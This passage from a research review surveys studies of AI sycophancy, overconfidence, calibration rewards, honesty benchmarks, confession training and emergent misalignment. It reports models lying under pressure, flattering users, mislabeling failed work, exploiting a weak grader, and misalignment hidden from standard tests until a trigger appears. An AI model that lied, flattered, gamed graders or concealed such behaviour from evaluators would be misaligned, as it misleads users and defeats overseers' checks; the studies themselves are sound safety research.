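Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that empathy is mostly not the cause of these declines. They trained models on the original, unrewritten ChatGPT replies as a control, which the earlier study lacked. They used about ten times as many conversations as that study and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

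Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on common misconceptions fell by 7 points with the original replies and 6 with the warm ones. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy by about 7 points on trivia and 5 on medical questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models lost abilities because the chat data looked so different from the tests.

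Differences in the models and training data may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. The cold control worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more, while Shi and colleagues used small models, which may lose more from any fine-tuning. The unedited replies Shi and colleagues used also came from an older ChatGPT, and imitating a weaker model could lower accuracy regardless of tone.

Their results provide much less evidence about sycophancy. Before training, the three models already gave the agreeable answer 94–96% of the time on the sycophancy test, so warmth could barely increase that rate. Their experiment also didn't include the earlier experiment's comparison of questions with and without a user's false belief.

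Another of their experiments suggests that tone does matter. They took 4,803 examples from existing datasets on subjects closer to the tests and had GPT-4o answer every prompt twice, once warmly and once in a tone that matched the subject: direct for mathematics, firm for prompts that invited sycophancy, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Models trained on the matched tones scored 7 to 29 points higher on the MASK honesty test than models trained on uniform warmth. The answers may also have differed in substance, since a firm reply to a false claim is more likely to correct it.

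The uniformly warm models received the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons, ahead of the models with matched tones. The matched tones made all three models less sycophantic, but the models still gave the agreeable answer more than 90% of the time.

### Less positive emotion, more harshness

If warmth training can increase sycophancy, reducing warmth might decrease it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea at Anthropic in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They used synthetic stories about emotions such as happiness, calm, fear and desperation to extract a direction for each one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. These directions represent emotion concepts and affect the model's behavior, but they don't show that the model feels anything.

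Steering Claude toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from positive emotions made it less sycophantic but harsher. A developer who wants honest but kind answers would therefore be replacing sycophancy with harshness.

The trade-off may depend on the model. When other researchers repeated the experiment, steering toward positive emotion again increased sycophancy in Qwen-2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Steering away from it made Qwen harsher, but Gemma showed no harshness at any steering strength. They also tried steering toward approval-seeking, which strongly increased sycophancy in both models. After they removed the part of the approval-seeking direction that it shared with positive emotion, it no longer strongly increased sycophancy, and the replies stayed warm. Warm wording and agreement with false claims therefore seem at least partly separable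 in these models.

### Does suppressed sycophancy come back in another form?

A model might also replace one kind of sycophancy with another. Coetzee, a software engineer, argued in 2026 that this happened over several months of working with Claude. He first banned stock phrases such as "great question", using written instructions and a filter that forced the model to rewrite any reply containing them. The flattering words mostly disappeared, but he then noticed the model softening claims and being too cautious with him. After he added instructions against this, he caught it accepting one of his false premises without checking it.

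Coetzee calls this "symptom substitution" and believes each fix pushed the same tendency into a less visible form. His evidence is very weak. He was the only user, and he identified all seven cases himself. The model also helped draft the paper. Above all, he didn't measure the later forms of sycophancy before banning the phrases. The model may have been accepting his false premises all along, and he may have noticed only once the more obvious flattery was gone.

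His instructions may also simply have failed. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic left the effect of a user's framing largely unchanged, and in some models increased it. Even if substitution occurred in Coetzee's conversations, training could work differently because, unlike instructions and filters, it changes the model's weights.

Better-controlled experiments mostly suggest that changing one form of sycophancy leaves the others as they were. When researchers removed weights from Llama-3.1-8B to make it less sycophantic, its inflated feedback on users' work barely changed. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that steering praise did not alter agreement with false claims. Yang and colleagues' finding is the closest match to Coetzee's claim, since fine-tuning made their models abandon fewer correct answers but echo more opinions. But they used ordinary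 fine-tuning, so the two changes could have come from different training examples.

Training a model to avoid one fault can make another worse. For example, when Lamparth and colleagues penalized long answers, the model became more confident and less accurate. Nobody has shown that reducing one form of sycophancy increases another.

The finished model may look the same whether inflated praise was there all along or was caused by training against agreement, but the difference matters to a developer. If the praise was already there, the developer can train against it as a separate problem, but if the training caused it, each new fix could create another fault. Jain and colleagues point out that two models with the same sycophancy score can fail for different reasons, so a single score would hide either problem.

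Coetzee proposes a reasonable test for substitution. Researchers would suppress only flattering phrases in one group of conversations, suppress nothing in another, and measure every form of sycophancy in both. If substitution occurs, the model should give in to pressure or accept false premises more often in the first group. He also suggests suppressing sycophancy by steering the model's activations, which would show whether substitution happens only when the model is following instructions.

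## Do overconfidence and deception change separately from sycophancy?

Researchers have made models much less overconfident with little or no loss of accuracy, so overconfidence seems fairly easy to reduce on its own. But they have rarely checked whether sycophancy changed too. Deception is harder to study because a false statement may be an honest mistake. One promising method teaches models to admit their faults afterward but doesn't prevent those faults.

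### Measuring overconfidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions, assigns 90% confidence to each answer, and gets six right. A model is *calibrated* if the answers it assigns 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, so this one is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

The *Brier score* measures how far each stated confidence is from what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - a_i)^2$$

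$q_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each right answer contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one contributes $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so the model scores $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.33$. Lower scores are better, and the model would have scored 0.24 if it had said 60% each time.

When a fraction $p$ of the answers are right and all have the same confidence $q$, the score splits into two parts:

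$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

In the example, the two parts are 0.09 and 0.24. The model can remove the first just by stating a different number. It can reduce the second only by getting more answers right or learning which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

Many papers also report the *calibration error*. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The calibration error here is 0.30. This measure doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

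Confidence can mean the number a model gives or the probability it assigns to its answer, and the two can differ. Measured confidence also depends on how the question is asked. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to choose a number.

### What later training does to confidence

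Chat models are usually more confident than the pretrained models they come from. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three pretrained models with their chat versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table averages the results over the three sets.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, chat | Stated confidence, pretrained | Stated confidence, chat |
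|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4% | 75.5% | 48.1% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.7% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% | 78.6% | 45.6% | 56.0% |

Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, usually by much more than accuracy did. Llama went from underconfident to overconfident, while Qwen remained underconfident on average.

The same model's calibration can improve by one measure of confidence and worsen by another. Calibration error based on answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, from an average of 4.9 percentage points to 13.2. When we used stated confidence instead, the error fell in six of the nine, largely because the pretrained models had started out too unsure.

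These comparisons don't separate fine-tuning from preference training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *The Alignment Paradox*, using the published stages of Tülu 3. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as near-certain if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Stage of Tülu 3 | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
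|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Much of the increase in near-certain errors came from the model being near-certain more often. But the share of near-certain answers that were wrong also roughly tripled. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length doesn't explain the change.

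The paper is better evidence about confidence than about accuracy, because it reports Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy falling by about ten points between the pretrained and chat versions in one part and rising by more than ten in another.

The human preference for confident answers can't explain all of this, because the last stage of Tülu 3's training used automatic checks instead of raters' choices. The way rewards work may be part of the reason. Suppose a model's best answer to some type of question is right 60% of the time. Fine-tuning on correct answers pushes the probability of that answer toward 60%, but a reward for being right pushes it toward 100%, because the model gets the most reward by always giving that answer.

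*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same data. Fine-tuning produced well-calibrated probabilities, while reinforcement learning and a common form of preference training made calibration worse. The preference data was unusual because the rejected answers to trivia and math questions were blank, so the model may have learned that any answer was better than none.

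Current models differ widely in how overconfident they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but got about 82% of its answers right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

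### Do confidence and sycophancy rise together?

If one mechanism produced both overconfidence and sycophancy, they should change together during training. As noted earlier, OLMo-2 gave in to bare objections more often as its later training progressed, while Tülu 3 did so less often during preference training. Yet Yao and colleagues found that both models' preference for their own answers grew at those stages.

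The two can therefore move in opposite directions, at least for this kind of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues call them "different knobs". However, they measure how strongly a model prefers its answer, which is overconfidence only if the answer is wrong too often.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A model with this bias could still abandon its answer as soon as the user objects.

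In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested the link directly by training Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic. The model earned one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost one for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Sahoo then measured calibration on 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions.

Calibration hardly changed, despite the paper's title. The calibration error was 0.097 before the sycophancy training and 0.103 afterward, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). A comparison model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers scored 0.099. Accuracy also barely changed, from 55.6% to 54.9%.

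This may not be evidence that sycophancy and overconfidence are separate, because the main results don't include how sycophantic the model became. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sample conversations, and Sahoo thinks it resisted the reward. If training barely increased sycophancy, we would expect little change in calibration even if sycophancy and overconfidence were closely linked.

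The reward also included up to half a point for confident wording, so if calibration had worsened, we couldn't have told whether sycophancy or this bonus was the cause. A better test would leave out the bonus, train until sycophancy clearly rose, and then measure both stated confidence and answer probabilities.

Lamparth and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence from training that penalized long answers. The model's stated confidence rose and its accuracy fell, but its sycophancy did not change significantly.

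### Correcting the reward for confidence

If reward models favor confident answers, one remedy is to correct the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tried two ways of doing this. The first trained the reward model on answers with random confidence scores attached. The model learned to prefer high scores on answers that raters had chosen and low scores on answers they had rejected.

The second method left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores during training. It removed the stated confidence from an answer, scored what remained, and compared the result with a running average. The adjusted reward was

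$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar{r}$ is the running average and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. For an answer one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points. For an answer one point below average, it subtracts 0.8.

Both methods reduced calibration error compared with standard preference training, with similar or better accuracy. On a set of school math problems, for example, the first method lowered Llama3-8B's error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. The models also kept their general chat abilities.

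Neither method requires labels showing which answers are correct. This makes them easier to use, but it could cause problems with sycophancy because both treat a preferred or high-scoring answer as a good one. If a reward model gives high scores to answers that agree with a user's false claim, the second method would reward the language model for agreeing confidently. The researchers did not test whether this happens.

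### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

A reward based on known answers avoids that problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer a question and then state its confidence. They gave it one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier penalty:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

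$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals $p$, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The remaining term is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The next table shows why the reward needs both parts. It gives the average reward for a question where the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

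| What the model does | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer at 90% confidence | 0.60 | −0.33 | 0.27 |
| Gives its best answer at 60% confidence | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gives a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for correctness alone does not penalize overconfidence. When training uses only the Brier penalty, a model's best strategy is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report zero confidence in it. Training for calibration could therefore teach a model to give answers it believes are false. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which a reward avoids this problem.

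The result also depends on the choice of penalty. Log loss, another common penalty, has no upper limit. Under log loss, the best answer at 60% confidence would score an average of −0.07 even with the point for correctness, so the deliberately wrong answer would still score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They sometimes removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so that it would have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

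| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other datasets, it halved the pretrained model's error to 0.21, which is still large, whereas the ordinary reward increased the error. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to the same question when only one could be right.

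Prompting alone helped much less. When the researchers told the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on similar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 without that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Damani and colleagues tried adding a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning on math problems. This gave the best calibration on other subjects, lowering the error from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew. If so, the loss came from how they taught calibration rather than from better calibration itself.

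Later work supports that reading. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that the confidence levels a model already uses limit what reinforcement learning can do. If a model almost always outputs 95% confidence, training has few chances to reward 60%. A special round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods tested, without reducing accuracy. Shapira and colleagues' theorem places the same limit on how reinforcement learning can change sycophancy.

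*CALIBER* (2026) found a related problem when training models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. If the early estimates varied too little, they collapsed to a few values and never recovered.

A model can also learn to predict its own accuracy without stating a number. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterward. Part of the gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the researchers asked the untrained models for a number but read the trained models' confidence from their activations.

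These experiments show that developers can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy much, but they provide little evidence about the other faults. Damani and colleagues tested accuracy and calibration, and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* also tested general chat quality. Neither tested sycophancy or deception, and the later work also concentrates on accuracy and calibration.

Training a model to notice weak answers could plausibly increase or reduce sycophancy. The model might accept more valid corrections, but it might also give in more easily when a user objects. The usual calibration tests would help settle this if they included conversations in which the user is sometimes right to object and sometimes wrong.

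### Telling a lie from a mistake

Calibration training should make a model's mistakes easier to spot, but it won't necessarily stop the model from stating something it believes is false. The MASK benchmark from Ren and colleagues tests for this separately, by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives to neutral prompts.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns one checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. People wrote the pressure prompts, which might ask for a persuasive press statement. A second AI model extracts the claim from each answer. Comparing the neutral answer with the truth gives a separate score for accuracy.

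The poverty rate was in fact above 5%, so there are four possible results.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate and honest |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | Inaccurate but honest |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Accurate but lying |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | Inaccurate and lying, though the final statement is true |

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six things a model may be pressured to do: misstate well-known facts, hide facts given in its instructions, defend an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft, or write disinformation.

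Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, because these might change what the model believed. In many sycophancy tests, by contrast, a user's suggestion may change the model's belief as well as its answer. If the model is sincerely persuaded, it is being sycophantic but not deceptive.

Among ten leading models from 2024 and early 2025, lie rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Many other answers were evasive, and none of these models was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. The automated scoring agreed with hand labels on 86% of 150 sampled examples, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

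As described earlier, models trained with more compute were more accurate but less honest. This is good evidence that models don't become more honest just by becoming more accurate. It is weaker evidence that knowledge makes models lie, because of how the benchmark counts lies.

The honesty score is one minus the lie rate, and a model with no consistent belief about a fact can't lie about it. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 50 of 100 facts and a large model about 90, and each lies on half of those facts. The small model lies 25 times and the large one 45 times, so the large model gets a lower honesty score even though both lie equally often when they have a belief. This could explain some of the negative correlation between compute and honesty. Differences in how companies train their models could also contribute.

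MASK doesn't measure sycophancy, so these results can't show whether deception and sycophancy change together. EMERGE used MASK's questions and found that bad training could raise deception scores a lot while barely changing sycophancy, though there are doubts about those scores.

Ren and colleagues partly improved models' honesty by changing their internal activations. They also found that models often admitted lying when asked afterward. If a model can report a lie it has just told, a developer might be able to train the reporting separately from the lying.

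### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can be asked for a *confession* by a system message after it answers a user. The confession is a second output that lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about.

The main answer receives the usual reward, which combines correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. The confession has a separate reward that depends only on its honesty and completeness. Admitting a fault in the confession doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer, so hiding the fault wouldn't protect the model's score.

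In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and labeled them with the requested word counts. In the confession, it admitted that it hadn't met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its faults. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of those cases.

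The strongest evidence that behavior and reporting can change separately comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both answers and confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which seemed to improve but actually got worse. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end they listed nearly all of its failures to comply.

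OpenAI suggests that an honest confession is usually easier to write than a convincing false one. If so, honesty is the simplest way to score well, even with a weak grader. Most missed confessions came from confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. A model can't confess to an error it hasn't detected, so confessions should be more useful against deception than against overconfidence or hallucination.

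This explanation depends on false confessions being hard to write. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critic agreed that this is probably true today but doubted it would last. If a task is too difficult for the grader to check the answer, the grader may also be unable to check a false report that everything is fine. The reward would then give the model little reason to be honest.

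OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it, and that the experiment was a small proof of concept. In its account, OpenAI names scheming, exploiting graders, breaking instructions and hallucinating. It doesn't report whether the model would admit to having agreed with a user just to please them, or whether confession training changed how often it did so.

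## Why is a broad change easier to learn than a narrow one?

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice often becomes harmful in general, although its training examples cover only medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. However, they had to force training toward this narrow result, and when they stopped forcing it, the model became generally misaligned.

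### Training a model to be bad only at medicine

After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a Qwen model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

The researchers first tried to limit the bad behavior to medical advice by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With twelve good examples for every bad one, general misalignment fell to zero, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

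They had more success with a penalty on changing the model's answers to other questions. GPT-4o turned each medical example into a matching one on another subject, such as finance, with a good answer and a bad one. The researchers then trained the model on the bad medical advice while penalizing any change in its predictions on the other subjects. Training minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}$$

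The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model finds the bad medical answers improbable. The second is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from the original model's, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. For a single next word, a standard form is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the original model's probability for the word $y$ and $p(y)$ is the trained model's.

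Suppose a user asks what to do with some savings, and the original model outputs "diversify" with 90% probability and "gamble" with 10%. If training changes these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.04$. If it changes them to 50% each, the divergence is about 0.51. The probabilities move four times as far in the second case, but the divergence is more than eleven times as large.

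Suppose a broad change lowers the medical loss to 1.0 and causes the 50–50 split on savings, while a narrow change lowers the medical loss only to 1.1 but doesn't change the savings answer. Training without a penalty favors the broad change, but with $\lambda = 1$ the total is 1.51 for the broad change and 1.10 for the narrow one, so training favors the narrow change.

With a strong enough penalty, the real model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. At least by this measure, the model learned the medical task just as well when the change was kept narrow.

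A weaker penalty could produce a model that only looked narrow. It gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the changes that training had made to it. The model had learned the broad change, but too weakly to affect its answers noticeably. A developer could use the same test to check whether a side effect is absent or just too weak to notice.

The researchers also found narrow solutions without a penalty. Repeating about four medical examples many times sometimes kept the damage narrow, as did training only one layer somewhat past the middle of the network. But these solutions worked poorly, because the model gave bad medical advice much less often.

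### Comparing the two solutions

To find out why training tends to produce the broad solution, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad versions of three kinds of change to a model: a steering vector, a minimal adapter and a larger adapter. All three acted on the same middle layer.

They measured *efficiency* by scaling each change up or down and recording the loss on the medical examples at each size. The broad solution usually reached its lowest loss with a smaller change, and that loss was lower than the narrow solution's lowest.

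We would expect some of this from the penalty alone, because a change that has to leave other subjects unaffected can't fit the medical examples better than the best change without that restriction. The difference in size also fits the earlier gradient arithmetic, in which a step that leaves a linked behavior unchanged has to be longer to make the same progress.

They measured *stability* by adding noise to each change. If $x$ is the trained change and $y$ is random noise perpendicular to it, the disturbed version is

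$$x' = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon y$$

With $\epsilon = 0.6$, for example, 0.8 of the original change remains. If the noise vector has the same length as the original change, the total size stays the same and only the direction changes. The medical loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three setups.

The most convincing test was to remove the penalty from a narrow model and continue training on the same medical examples. The steering vector and the adapters all moved back to the broad solution. Moving toward the broad solution therefore lowered the medical loss further, and only the penalty had kept the model narrow. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made it narrow.

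Pretraining may explain why the broad solution is easier to learn. For a change of a given size, the broad solution altered the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did. This fits the idea that the model learned a harmful character in pretraining and fine-tuning only has to strengthen it.

This part of the explanation is still a hypothesis. Soligo and colleagues ran no pretraining experiments, and they acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis. They calculated the measures for solutions they had already found, without testing whether the measures could predict how a model trained on a new dataset would generalize.

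### Is it costly to be bad only sometimes?

Commenters on the work suggested another reason: a narrow model has to follow a rule like "if the question is medical, give bad advice", while a broad model can give bad advice every time. When the narrow model fails to recognize a medical question, it gives the bad answer a low probability and its loss is high, because the loss for an answer with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$, which grows very large as $p$ approaches zero.

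Suppose the broad model gives every bad medical answer a probability of 90%, for an average loss of 0.105. The narrow model gives 98 of 100 bad answers a probability of 95%, but it mistakes the other two questions for non-medical ones and gives their bad answers a probability of 0.1%. Its average loss is

$$0.98 \times 0.051 + 0.02 \times 6.91 \approx 0.19$$

The narrow model does better on 98% of the questions and still has the higher loss. This can happen without any outright mistakes. If the model assigns only a 95% probability to a question about jaw pain being medical, it will put slightly less probability on the training answer, and these small losses add up over thousands of examples.

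One objection to this explanation is that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. If a model treated borderline questions as medical, it would give some bad dental advice, but that wouldn't make it hostile to humanity. The explanation also relies on the assumption that bad medical advice and general hostility are already linked in the model.

If this explanation is right, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice when a question is less obviously medical. Soligo and colleagues didn't test this in their comparison. The narrow model's return to the broad solution is consistent with the explanation, but also with any other reason for the broad solution's lower loss.

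Indirect evidence suggests that the broad solution isn't a simple rule of being bad everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) measured how far 822 ordinary chat prompts were from the training prompts in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to the more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the correlation at the layer where it was strongest, so the link for a single prompt is probably weaker.

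Soligo and colleagues had found cosine similarities above 0.8 between misalignment directions from models trained on different bad datasets. Li and colleagues also questioned whether there is one general misalignment direction. In an Olmo model, they found a similarity of about 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and financial advice, but about −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. The broad solution may therefore be several solutions, each covering prompts that resemble its training data.

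Models can also fail to learn a condition that is easy to recognize. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered in German, even to Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the combined set answered Michael in German 72% of the time and always answered other users in English.

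They explain this with a simple regression. The 5,000 lists always combine the number task with the name, so nothing in them shows which of the two goes with German. The other lists show that the task alone doesn't, which leaves the name. The predicted strength of the habit when the name appears is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of examples with the name, $n_c$ is the number without it, and $q$ is how closely the two sets match, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 lists alone and 76% after adding the 100,000 matching ones.

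A name is easy to recognize, so errors in detecting the condition can't explain why the first model ignored it. The model's training data lacked examples showing that the name mattered. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice has the same gap, because the data contain no good answers to non-medical questions. But this gap can't be the full explanation, because misalignment still spread when Soligo and colleagues supplied such answers.

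The forum post *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* describes experiments that give the model an easier condition by putting a fixed phrase, such as "medical query" or the meaningless "flamingo burrito", in the system prompt of every bad medical example. The general test questions used the normal system prompt. The misfire explanation predicts less misalignment on those questions, because the model can't easily overlook a fixed phrase. But misalignment could also fall because the model behaves normally on any prompt that looks different enough from its training data.

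### Can a different learning schedule find a narrow solution?

If the narrow solution were only hard to find, changing how training searches for a solution might help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using Qwen2.5-32B and risky financial advice. They varied the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step. Some schedules lowered it smoothly, and others repeatedly raised it again, which can move a model from one solution to another.

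Runs with lower training loss generally behaved worse. In some pairs of runs, the one with lower loss also had better general behavior, by as much as 16–17 points out of 100 on the usual 24 test questions. That largest advantage shrank to about four points on 200 general questions and about two on 320 questions about harm, so most of it was probably noise. These results come from only one model and one dataset, but they fit Soligo and colleagues' finding that the broad solution has the lower loss.

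Stopping training before the loss gets that low may work better for some tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Seven of these runs became misaligned, but in five of them an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task without significant misalignment. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default kept 97.7% of the coding performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

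These results are more encouraging than those of Betley and colleagues, whose model was still improving at the coding task as its misalignment grew. But they may be somewhat optimistic, because Schreiber and Goldstein chose the stopping points after seeing the test results, and a statistically insignificant change can still be real.

Early stopping failed to separate bad medical advice from broader misalignment. All 12 models became misaligned, after learning 39% of the task on average, and none learned 90% of it before that happened. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that their test covers safety and harm, which reckless medical advice also involves. Some of what they measured as spread may therefore be the trained habit itself.

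### Does mixing in harmless data prevent the spread?

Soligo and colleagues found that mixing in good advice didn't work, but Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) had much better results in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad examples from code, law, medicine and security, then repeated the training with 5% extra data made up of ordinary harmless requests and answers.

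They also tried choosing the extra examples by scoring each answer on how much less probable it was for deliberately misaligned models than for a normal one, then using the answers with the largest gaps. They left out refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent. The table shows their results averaged over the four subjects.

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
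|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples only | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| With 5% random harmless data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| With 5% selected harmless data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The selected data removed almost all of the general misalignment without weakening the trained habit. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern was similar in all four subjects and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

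Surprisingly, 5% harmless data worked here, although Soligo and colleagues' model became misaligned even with five good examples for every bad one. The two teams used different models and different harmless data, but *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that no single property of the added data explains why such results disagree. Much of the disagreement came from the test, because the standard questions are short and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment. The study also identified a region of the model's activations that predicts which harmless data will work, and rewriting data to fall within that region reduced the variation in results.

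Mixing harmless data into the training set can also hide the spread of misalignment from the standard test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked it to answer the same questions as a Python string, 25.0% of its answers were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python-string answers was still 22.3%.

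The same thing happened without code. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

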